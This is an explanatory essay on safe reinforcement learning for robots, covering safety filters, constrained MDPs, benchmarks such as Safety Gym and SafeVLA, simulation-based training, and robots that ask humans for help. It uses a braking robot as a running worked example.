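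A shield needs a finite model, so someone has to divide the floor into cells and the speeds into bands. The number of combinations grows as fast as the grid in reachability analysis. If the rules are unrestricted, build time can also grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) use a restricted class of rules that is easier to handle but can still require that something good eventually happens, such as a delivery. Without that requirement, a shield could satisfy its rule by never letting the robot move. They also note that ordinary shields fail when the surroundings violate the engineer's assumptions. Their system detects these violations and rewrites the rules while the robot runs.

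### A filter built for the wrong floor

All these checks depend on assumptions about how the robot moves. Suppose the engineers test the braking robot on a dry floor and give the filter a deceleration of 2 m/s². At 2 m/s, the filter lets the robot come within 1.0 m of a wall before it must brake. On a wet floor, that is 33 cm too late, and the robot hits the wall at 1 m/s, just as it hit the pallet. The filter calculates correctly and brakes at the right moment for a dry floor. In control barrier function terms, the wet floor leaves no action that satisfies the condition.

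During an emergency stop, the filter can detect the wet floor only after it is too late to stop in the space available. After 0.1 s of full braking, the robot is moving at 1.85 m/s instead of the expected 1.80 m/s. At that speed it needs 1.14 m to stop on the wet floor, but it has only 0.81 m left.

The usual remedy is to build the filter for the worst braking rate. With 1.5 m/s², it starts to brake at 1.33 m and the robot stops in time on both floors. When the robot can see far ahead, this adds only about 0.17 s per stop on a dry floor. It loses more time where shelves and corners leave only 1 m of clear view, because it must then stay at or below 1.73 m/s. If the engineers also want to cover an oil patch that allows only 0.5 m/s², the limit falls to 1 m/s and every trip takes twice as long as at full speed. Someone has to decide which floors are bad enough to leave out, and the filter offers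 no protection on those.

### Filters that work from camera images

The state of an open bag of sweets is much harder to write down than that of a robot in front of a wall, and there is no convenient equation for spilling. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore apply reachability analysis inside a world model. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and the world model predicts how each action changes it. People only have to label images as showing a failure or not. A neural network then learns V from runs that take place entirely inside the world model, which produces a *latent safety filter*.

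In simulation, the filter could recognise a failure before it happened. In one run, an arm reached for a block between two others and pushed those two too hard. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The researchers trained the filter on 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 with spills. They also trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. Fifteen runs are too few for a precise failure rate, but the difference is large. The filter also restrained a human operator who pulled too sharply, and it did not hinder a well-trained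 policy. It did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M bag, which are stiffer than the Skittles bags in its training data.

A world model can be badly wrong about situations it has no data on. In one simulation, a model predicted that a car driving into an unfamiliar obstacle would reappear somewhere safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore treats unfamiliar situations themselves as failures. Its filter, UNISafe, uses several neural networks that each predict the next latent state and how much it will vary by chance. If the predictions differ by more than chance explains, the networks lack data, and the filter steers the robot away from the situation.

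The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on held-out data to guarantee how often predictions will be right. Here, the guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on an arm that pulls blocks out of a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell again in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the earlier latent filter. This shows that UNISafe can interrupt bad sequences in time. But every sequence was a known failure and did not adapt to the filter's corrections, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often a working robot would fail.

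Both of these filters switch abruptly from the policy to the fallback, which can leave the robot stuck. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* replaces the switch with the nearest-action rule. This rule requires a smooth margin, but a classifier trained only to distinguish "spilled" from "not spilled" gives nearly every action the same score until just before a spill. Nakamura and colleagues therefore penalise sudden jumps in the margin during training. They also train V on the task policy's actions as well as on cautious ones, because V will have to score both. Their filter, LatentCBF, scores about 7,600 candidate actions in 10 ms and picks the permitted one closest to the policy's proposal. They tested it on the bag task with 60 trials per method.

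| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Abrupt switch | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The abrupt switch prevented every spill, but the robot completed the task no more often than it did without a filter.

UNISafe can also miss a wrong prediction if all its networks make it. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions continued to agree until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with the next camera image. When the errors grow, it considers a wider range of possible next states and judges the action by the worst of them. In the simulation, it steered the car clear. The method is reactive, as they acknowledge, so it can help only if the errors appear while there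 is still time to act. The braking robot on the wet floor would have to detect the slip during an earlier, gentler stop.

### When the filter can't see the danger

Critics point out that a filter checks the state measured by the sensors, which may differ from the true state. If the braking robot's distance reading is 0.2 s old, the robot is 40 cm closer to the wall than the filter calculates. Even on a dry floor, the filter then brakes at 0.6 m instead of 1.0 m, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.26 m/s. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, concludes that formal checks give strong guarantees only when the state estimates and the assumed physics fit the task.

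A guarantee about a latent safety filter's average failure rate can hide a much higher rate for one kind of danger, even one that is clearly visible in the camera images. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a maze with a movable block that appeared only in the camera images. They built 600 pairs of scenes in which the same push was safe with the block in one place and dangerous with it in another. The world model's encoder had left the block out of its latent state, so a filter that used that state could not tell the two scenes apart in any pair. They had set the filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. It accepted 1.8% overall, but 15.3% of those that were dangerous because of the block.

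Defenders reply that engineers can repair much of this. If a robot moving at 2 m/s has a known delay of 0.2 s, engineers can allow 40 cm of extra distance. Mootz and colleagues trained a second encoder on safety labels alone, and a filter that used it accepted only 2.9% of the dangers caused by the block. Checking predictions against images can help with delays too. In 480 hardware runs, Cao and Bansal replayed recordings of an arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan towards a bin. When the camera images were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, the best earlier filter prevented only half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's. These repairs work for errors that someone has anticipated or that the sensors eventually reveal, but not for a glass door that no sensor detects.

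### When stopping does harm

Braking is a good fallback for a robot on four wheels, but a balancing robot falls over if its motors stop. If a weight balanced on a 1 m pole leans by 2° and nothing corrects it, it will lean by about 23° one second later. To slow down, a two-wheeled balancing robot first has to drive its wheels forward so that its body leans back. Stopping can also come too late for a stable robot. Once an arm has yanked an open bag of sweets upwards too fast, the sweets will spill even if the arm slows down.

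Reachability analysis avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on stopping being safe. It searches for the best available action, which for a balancing robot may be a quick step forward. Mootz and colleagues give a test for any fallback. From the current state, the fallback must avoid harm for a set number of steps and end in a state where it can continue safely for as long as necessary. Their fallback was braking, and in all 2,500 simulated checks the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards.

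The same test should apply to the emergency stop. UNISafe halts the robot when even its fallback action has an uncertain outcome. Halting is reasonable for an arm bolted to a table, but on a walking robot it might cause the fall the filter is meant to prevent. People who write safety standards for balancing robots face the same problem. The filter on such a robot must act while the robot can still recover, and the engineers need a good model of the recovery as well as of the danger.

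### What a cautious filter keeps the robot from learning

A filter that refuses too many safe actions can also deprive the learner of useful data. In the maze, the filter that couldn't detect the block refused 30% of safe actions, and the robot reached 39% of the goals it could have reached. With the second encoder, the filter refused 16% of safe actions, and in the tests with the planner the robot reached 72% of those goals, as many as without any filter. Some of the caution therefore came from a poor filter and didn't make the robot safer. However, more runs ended in contact with a wall, 6% instead of 1%.

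In the braking example, even a strict filter lets the robot learn. It restricts speed near walls, but it doesn't need to forbid a hard stop on open floor, which shows whether the floor is wet. If the floor is dry, the engineers could let the filter use the higher braking rate until someone next mops. When the policy proposes to speed up and the filter brakes instead, the learner's records must show that the robot braked. Otherwise, the policy will learn that speeding up near a wall leads to a gentle stop.

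The objection is harder to answer when the filter itself has to learn from data. A latent filter can only prevent failures that its world model can predict, so someone has to cause failures, such as spilling the sweets, to collect training data. Seo and colleagues measured the effect of such data using a simulated car. They trained filters on 1,000 careful drives plus a varying number of random ones, some of which crashed. With no random drives, the earlier latent filter separated safe states from unsafe ones no better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 50%, while UNISafe reached 84%. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

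UNISafe needs fewer accidents to learn from because it keeps the robot away from anything it has no data on, but this also prevents the robot from collecting that data. Seo and colleagues suggest that future robots could instead earn a reward for visiting places where the model is uncertain, as SOOPER's policy does.

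## Limiting average harm and making the mistakes in simulation

Spilling sweets in a simulator to train a filter does no real harm. Many engineers therefore let the robot make most of its mistakes in simulation, and require only that the finished policy's expected harm stay below a set limit.

They argue that the stricter guarantees protect no one if nobody can compute them for a real robot. Nobody can carry out an exact reachability analysis for a seven-jointed arm, and SafeOpt's safety depends on the value of L that the engineers give it. Guarantees are even harder to obtain for robots that insert, cut or polish because, as *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* points out, good models of contact are difficult to build. A limit on expected harm needs no such model. The engineers supply a cost for each action, and a method that raises a policy's average reward can also hold down its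 average cost, even for a large network that works from camera images.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this kind of constrained learning as the standard form of the safe exploration problem. They also rejected Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the robot be able to return to earlier states, because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, it would stop a robot from chopping vegetables, which can't be undone.

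### A budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives every action a reward r and a separate cost c. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

E is the average over many episodes, where an episode is one rollout. The discount γ makes later steps count for less, and d is the budget. Each kind of harm can have its own cost and budget.

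Suppose a collision by the braking robot counts as 100 units of harm and the budget is 1 unit per episode. If we ignore the discount and assume at most one collision per episode, the robot may collide in one episode out of every hundred. At 200 deliveries a day, that is two collisions a day. To allow only one a year, the engineers would have to cut the budget to about 0.0014 units.

Designers could instead subtract a fixed penalty for collisions from the reward. But Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to drive dangerously, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. With a budget, designers can set the desired level of safety directly.

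A *chance constraint* limits a probability instead of an average. A robot that scrapes a wall once in every episode, at a cost of 1 unit, stays within the budget, but its chance of a scrape is 100%. Conversely, a robot that has ten collisions in 1% of its episodes and none in the rest meets a 1% limit on the probability of any collision, yet its expected cost is 10 units. The limit can also apply to the whole of training, as in SafeOpt's guarantee. To have at most a 1% chance of any collision in 10,000 training episodes, the robot must keep its risk per episode to about one in a million, whereas the budget allows a risk 10,000 times as high.

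The strictest version of the constraint requires the cost to stay below a limit at every step. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2026) that this is hard to learn, and that engineers often leave it to an external mechanism such as a safety filter.

### Putting a price on cost

The usual way to solve a CMDP is the *Lagrangian method*, which puts a price λ on each unit of cost and adjusts it during training:

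1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average cost C.
2. Improve the policy as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with r − λc as the reward.
3. Change the price to λ + α(C − d), or to zero if that is negative, where α sets how fast the price moves.
4. Repeat.

The penalty per unit of harm rises while the policy is over its harm budget and falls while it is under. Suppose the braking robot can drive fast or slowly. Fast driving earns 10 more units of reward per episode but causes a collision in 3% of episodes, for an average harm of 3 units per episode. Slow driving causes no collisions. The penalty starts at zero, α is 0.5, and in each round the policy uses whichever speed earns more reward after subtracting the current penalty.

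The robot drives fast as long as 3λ is less than 10. Each fast round is 2 units over budget and raises λ by 1, so the robot drives fast for four rounds, with λ at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and slows down when λ reaches 4. Each slow round is 1 unit under budget and lowers λ by 0.5. After two slow rounds λ is back at 3, and the robot then keeps alternating between one fast round and two slow ones. Its average cost over this cycle is exactly 1 unit, but every fast round still costs three times the budget, and the later rounds never fully offset the excess from the first four.

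A real policy changes more gradually, so the swings are smoother, but they still occur because the penalty adjusts only after the harm has happened. The ideal solution in this example is to drive fast in a random third of all episodes. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the best policy for a CMDP may have to be random in this way. This is an odd safety rule, since the robot uses its whole allowance of collisions whenever doing so increases its reward.

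*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, recalculates the trade-off between reward and cost at each update. It estimates how small changes to the policy would affect both, then picks the change that gains the most reward while keeping the estimated cost within its limit and the new policy's behaviour close to the old. If the policy is already over the limit, CPO looks for a change that reduces the cost. In one update, the braking robot might go from driving fast in 10% of episodes to 15%, but not from none to all.

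CPO can still exceed the budget, because its estimates are approximate and come from a limited number of episodes. If the robot collides in 3% of episodes, a batch of 30 has a 40% chance of containing no collisions. After such a batch, the Lagrangian method lowers the penalty on collisions and CPO allows the robot to move faster, even though the true collision rate is three times the budget.

### Safety Gym and what came after

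OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was the first large test of these methods. In its 18 constrained environments, a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes every episode. The robot is a simple point, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged machine called Doggo. Each step with an unsafe interaction counts as one violation, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per 1,000-step episode.

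They measured the reward and cost of the final policy, and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. They counted harm during training because they expected robots to start learning in the real world, since simulators of human behaviour would not be good enough. A cost rate of 0.025 matches the budget. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so one training run could include 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet the budget.

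PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms that ignore cost. The figures are averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above budget | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

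The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget but lost at least two-thirds of the reward. On Doggo they earned at most 5% of PPO's reward, which suggests that much of their safety there came from doing little of the task. CPO kept most of the reward but stayed far over budget, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. This result contradicted the 2017 CPO paper, whose first author, Achiam, also worked on the benchmark.

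CPO's poor showing may have been partly due to its implementation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor that adds tasks with speed limits, compares several implementations of each method by the ratio of average reward to average cost. CPO scored 0.27 in OpenAI's code, 0.17 in a second library and 0.56 in SafePO, the benchmark's own library. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.40, 0.46 and 0.51 respectively, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the implementation.

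Later researchers have also set stricter safety targets. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget to zero for the methods it compares on these tasks and reports the probability that an episode is safe. A method can qualify as having the best reward if at least half of its episodes are safe. That is a low threshold for a test that aims at almost certain safety, which suggests that these methods are still far from that goal.

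Ray and colleagues pointed out that a learner with no model of the world and no store of past experience must keep having accidents to learn about them, however well it is tuned. This is a strong argument for letting those accidents happen in simulation, where the cost rate no longer matters and only the final policy has to be safe.

### Training across many simulated worlds

The final policy has to work on a real robot, whose physics no simulator matches exactly. The common remedy is *domain randomisation*, training in many simulated worlds with different friction, masses, lighting or textures in the hope that reality resembles some of them. In a CMDP, the learner maximises average reward across these worlds while keeping average cost within the budget.

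That average can badly underestimate the real cost. Suppose the braking robot trains on 100 simulated floors, 99 dry and one wet, and always brakes from 2 m/s with a pallet 1 m ahead. It hits the pallet only on the wet floor, at a cost of 100 units, so its average cost is exactly 1 unit and it meets the budget. In a building with wet floors, it would hit the pallet in every episode, and its average cost would be 100 units.

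*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds pessimism to domain randomisation. At each simulated step, it also tries the proposed action in several other simulators with different physics. It measures how much the predicted next states vary, multiplies this by a constant and adds the result to the cost. A standard CMDP solver, such as CRPO or Primal-Dual, which Wendl and colleagues compared with SOOPER, then trains the policy using this increased cost.

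Gentle braking adds no penalty because it has the same result on a dry and a wet floor. Full braking slows the robot less on the wet floor, and this difference adds a penalty. The policy can avoid the penalty by driving slowly enough that it rarely needs to brake hard.

The proof relies on the real cost being at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between simulated and real physics. If the penalty is at least as large as that term, a policy that meets the budget in simulation also meets it in reality. But nobody can measure the distance without data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among simulators instead. Simulators that all leave out oil can agree with one another and be wrong. Disagreement can also miss rare conditions. If one floor in a hundred is wet, eight simulators chosen at random will all have dry floors 92% of the time and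 show no disagreement. Someone still has to choose the mix of floors and the size of the penalty.

To test SPiDR on hardware, the researchers trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 entirely in simulation, then ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. Plain domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both real robots, while SPiDR stayed within it. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the other policies often overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial, while an earlier robust method called RAMU completed 12% of its trials and fell in the rest. RAMU ran with its default settings, so it might have done better with tuning. These trials are too few to establish a low failure rate, but they show that meeting a budget in simulation does not guarantee meeting it on hardware,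 and that a fairly simple correction can help a great deal. The correction also takes little compute, since eight simulators were enough to keep the policies within budget in simulated tests.

### Large robot models under a budget

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot motion. Training one by trial and error on real robots is expensive, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) adds that unsafe exploration has physical consequences, unlike a chatbot's mistakes. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore applied the Lagrangian method in simulation, drawing on collections of 150,000 indoor scenes and 800,000 objects.

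SafeVLA defines five kinds of hazard. The robot can get stuck in a corner, hit an obstacle it has seen but can no longer see, or damage fragile things next to its target. It can also knock down an unstable object, such as a knife on the edge of a table, or touch dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove. Each violation counts as 1 unit of harm. The paper compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, which trains VLAs by reinforcement learning without a safety constraint.

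| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the cost fell by 83.58% and the success rate rose slightly. This is the best evidence that the approach scales to large models. But SafeVLA still averaged eight violations per fetch, which shows how much harm can remain after a large improvement.

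*VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training makes safety a soft goal and enforces no limit when the robot runs. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) add that a penalty on cost applies everywhere, so it makes the policy cautious even where there is no danger. In their method, a network estimates whether the robot can still stay safe after the proposed action, much as V does in reachability analysis. If it can, training improves only the reward; otherwise, training improves only safety, with a weight on safety that rises while the average cost is above its limit. The finished policy runs without a filter.

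A vision-language model supplies the costs by scoring each simulated camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. A person or program only has to label each whole run as safe or unsafe. Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in five simulated environments, and counted a run as a success only if the robot reached the goal without any violation. SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of fetch runs and ShieldVLA in 49%. ShieldVLA's cost was lower in all five environments, by 21% to 74%.

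They also isolated the effect of the switch between reward and safety. On a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, they replaced the switch with an ordinary penalty based on the same danger estimates. Safe successes dropped from 54% to 33%, while the cost rose only from 6.9 to 7.8. The switch therefore seems to help mainly by removing needless caution. ShieldVLA has not yet run on a physical robot, and it needs training data from near the boundary between safe and dangerous situations, which are hard to get when accidents are rare.

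Some of this training may not need a handmade simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains VLAs under a cost constraint inside a world model that predicts future video from the robot's actions. The mistakes happen in the predicted video, though a prediction error can hide a mistake.

### Learning without any unsafe visits

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, object that budgets and chance constraints both let the learner enter unsafe states during training. They collect all training data with a *behaviour policy* that acts randomly but stays within safe states, and that need not be good at the task. For the braking robot, this policy could pick random speeds up to 1.7 m/s, which are safe on either floor with a pallet 1 m away.

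A learner that has seen only safe runs has no evidence that 2 m/s is dangerous and may overrate it. The method therefore weights each action by how often the behaviour policy takes it. If Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of action a in state s, and π_b is the behaviour policy, the learned policy chooses a with probability proportional to

π_b(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

where a lower τ lets the learned policy depart further from the behaviour policy. The same weighting enters the calculation of Q. Suppose the behaviour policy drives at 1.0 m/s 90% of the time and at 1.7 m/s 10% of the time, with Q values of 5 and 10. With τ = 1, the learned policy drives at 1.7 m/s 94% of the time. It never drives at 2 m/s, however high the estimate for that speed, because the behaviour policy never does.

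Lim and colleagues add a small probability to every action to keep the mathematics well defined, and they concede that a small chance of unsafe states remains. They tested the method only on two small problems, a grid of 16 squares and a simulated pole balanced on a cart. The learned policies usually beat the behaviour policy, and they kept the pole closer to upright than policies from other methods that earned the same reward. When the method inferred a safe policy from recorded data with a continuous range of actions, it became too cautious and performed poorly.

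Like SOOPER, the method relies on a trusted cautious policy, but it cannot go beyond that policy. If the floor is dry, a robot using SOOPER can gradually speed up towards 2 m/s, while this robot will stay at 1.7 m/s until someone gives it a less cautious behaviour policy.

### What an average can hide

Very different harms can have the same average. If a scrape counts as 1 unit of harm and a crushed foot as 10,000, an average limit of 1 unit per episode permits either a scrape in every episode or one crushed foot every ten thousand episodes. Most people would find the second much worse. At that rate, a robot fleet making ten thousand deliveries a day would cause an average of one such injury a day.

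Defenders reply that a CMDP can limit the worst outcomes instead of the average. Ray and colleagues mention limits on conditional value at risk, the average harm over the worst few outcomes. In the collision example, the worst 1% of episodes under the original budget are all collisions, at 100 units each. If the engineers limit the average over that 1% to 1 unit, at most one episode in 10,000 may contain a collision. Such rare events are hard to study on a real robot, but the SPiDR researchers ran 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on one graphics card. At that rate, 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take about three minutes.

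A tail limit is an improvement, but it counts only the harms that someone has assigned a cost. Critics say that constrained learning therefore only moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that a robot can learn costs from human judgements, and that a rule against hitting people carries over between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular part. The simulator must also be able to produce the accident. If the people in it never step in front of the robot, neither the average nor the tail will include that collision.

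## Stopping or asking for help when unsure

A robot will eventually encounter something that both its simulator and its cost function left out, such as a person stepping out from behind a pallet. Some researchers conclude that a robot should detect when it is unsure of its best next action, ask a person to choose, and stay somewhere safe until they answer.

Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that better training can't remove the need for robots to ask for help when unsure. He imagines a coffee-making robot that has only worked on tidy counters and now finds a vase in its way. Nothing in its training data shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Engineers could add vases to the training data, but they can't add everything, and the world keeps changing. Constant human supervision would catch some errors, but it takes too many people, and they may react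 too slowly. Plaut therefore wants robots that work alone most of the time and ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

### When more than one answer passes

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a large language model. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five lettered options, as in a multiple-choice test, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

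Language models are often confident and wrong, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide how much confidence is enough. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 situations like those the robot will meet, and have a person mark the right option in each.
2. Give each situation an error score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q. In general, with N examples and an allowed error rate ε, it is number (N + 1)(1 − ε) in the list, rounded up.
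4. In a new situation, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the braking robot uses this method at the entrance to a corridor where it can see 1 m ahead. The right speed limit there is 2 m/s if the floor is dry and 1.73 m/s if it is wet. If q is 0.80, an option passes when the robot's confidence in it is at least 0.20. On a dull floor, the robot has a confidence of 0.9 in the higher limit and 0.1 in the lower one, so only the higher limit passes and the robot drives at 2 m/s. On a shiny floor, its confidence is 0.6 in the higher limit and 0.4 in the lower one, so both pass and the robot asks whether someone has just mopped.

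The method works because of a simple fact about ranking. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its error score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted together. It has a 90% chance of landing in the lowest 90, and in that case the right option passes. The guarantee is therefore

P(the right option is among those that pass) ≥ 1 − ε.

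This is true however bad the language model is, because with a worse model, more options pass the threshold and the robot asks for help more often. But the probability is an average over possible sets of examples as well as over new situations. For any particular set of 99 examples, the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 90%, and about one set in a hundred gives a rate below 82%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took up to four hours to label, and tightened the threshold so that 99% of such sets would meet the target.

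The average over situations matters more for safety. If 95% of corridors are dry, the right limit might pass 94% of the time on dry floors and only 14% on wet ones, and the overall rate would still be 90%. The guarantee also doesn't cover conditions that differ from those in the examples.

It also does not distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. If several wrong options pass, the person sees them and can halt the robot, but if only one option passes and it is wrong, the robot acts without asking anyone. All of the permitted 10% of failures could be of the second kind.

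A robot that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each of three independent steps gets all three right only 73% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore give each multi-step example task a single score, based on the step where the model had least confidence in the right option. They tested their method, KnowNo, on an arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

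| Hardware test | Target | Right plan | Task success | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials, 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo's plans met both targets, but the robot needed a person's help in nearly every sorting trial. In the kitchen, the robot also failed to carry out some correct plans, and the guarantee doesn't cover those failures. With a simpler rule that added up the language model's raw confidences, the robot needed help in 81% of kitchen trials to get the same share of plans right, so calibration does reduce how often it asks. A newer language model would probably reduce this further, but the robot would still have to ask which bowl someone meant when there were two.

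### Mistakes that nobody can undo

KnowNo's threshold stays fixed, so the robot doesn't ask for help less often as it gains experience. Plaut and co-authors have studied whether a robot can learn from the answers, gradually stop asking, and still avoid irreversible mistakes.

Without help, a robot cannot reliably avoid irreversible mistakes while learning. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. A robot faces the same choice if it stands in front of two unmarked doors, one to its charging dock and one to a stairwell. The usual proofs for trial-and-error learners don't apply here, because they assume that mistakes are recoverable or that the learner is regularly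 reset. Some proofs instead compare the learner with the best it could still do from wherever it has ended up, so a robot that has fallen down the stairwell can still meet their standard.

A mentor changes this by showing the robot, before it acts, what they would do in its place. The robot can then learn which door to use without trying the other. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, because the theory only guarantees that the robot will do nearly as well as the mentor.

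But even a perfect mentor isn't enough in general. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that if the share of steps on which the robot asks for help falls towards zero, its chance of catastrophe can approach 100% in the worst case. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where the right action in one section gives no clue to the right action in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the robot takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but there are about 450,000 of them, so the robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

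Two assumptions rule this case out. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples when errors are harmless. What the mentor did in one state must also be nearly as safe in a similar one, which the researchers call *local generalisation*. If μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and m(s) is the mentor's choice there, then

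|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

For the braking robot, this would mean that a speed the mentor chose on slightly damp concrete is almost as safe on slightly damper concrete. SafeOpt relies on a similar constant, but here the robot doesn't need to know its value.

In the algorithm, an ordinary learner proposes an action, and the robot finds the most similar state in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action. If that state is further away than a distance ε, the robot asks the mentor; otherwise it acts. It also asks at random on a small share of steps so that the learner keeps improving. The learner makes few mistakes, and each one adds a risk of at most L × ε, because the same action was right in a nearby state. The robot uses a smaller ε for a longer working life, and the total risk it adds to the mentor's own shrinks towards zero.

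Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that this algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The average loss per step and the rate of questions both fall towards zero without any resets, but extremely slowly. If n numbers describe the state, the total number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). To halve its rate of questions, the robot has to run 64 times as long when n = 2 and about four million times as long when n = 10.

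They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs to measure distances exactly and observe the whole state, but a robot that can't sense grip would treat a wet floor and a dry one as the same state.

Recognising unfamiliar situations is hard even when the change is clearly visible. Plaut describes tests on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. Two sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Two crude methods worked best. One asked for help whenever the policy gave a low probability to its most likely action. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that had been running for a long time was likely to get help. Plaut acknowledges that the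 second method works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. These results seem to me the most serious problem for the whole approach, since a robot that doesn't detect that a situation is unfamiliar won't ask for help.

### Taking over the controls

When robots learn in the physical world, people usually help by taking over. In the HG-DAgger method, a person watches the robot, takes control when the policy does badly, and then hands control back. The policy then learns to imitate the corrections. Wan and colleagues note that HG-DAgger also records how uncertain the policy was when drivers took over, so a trained self-driving policy can flag similar moments by itself.

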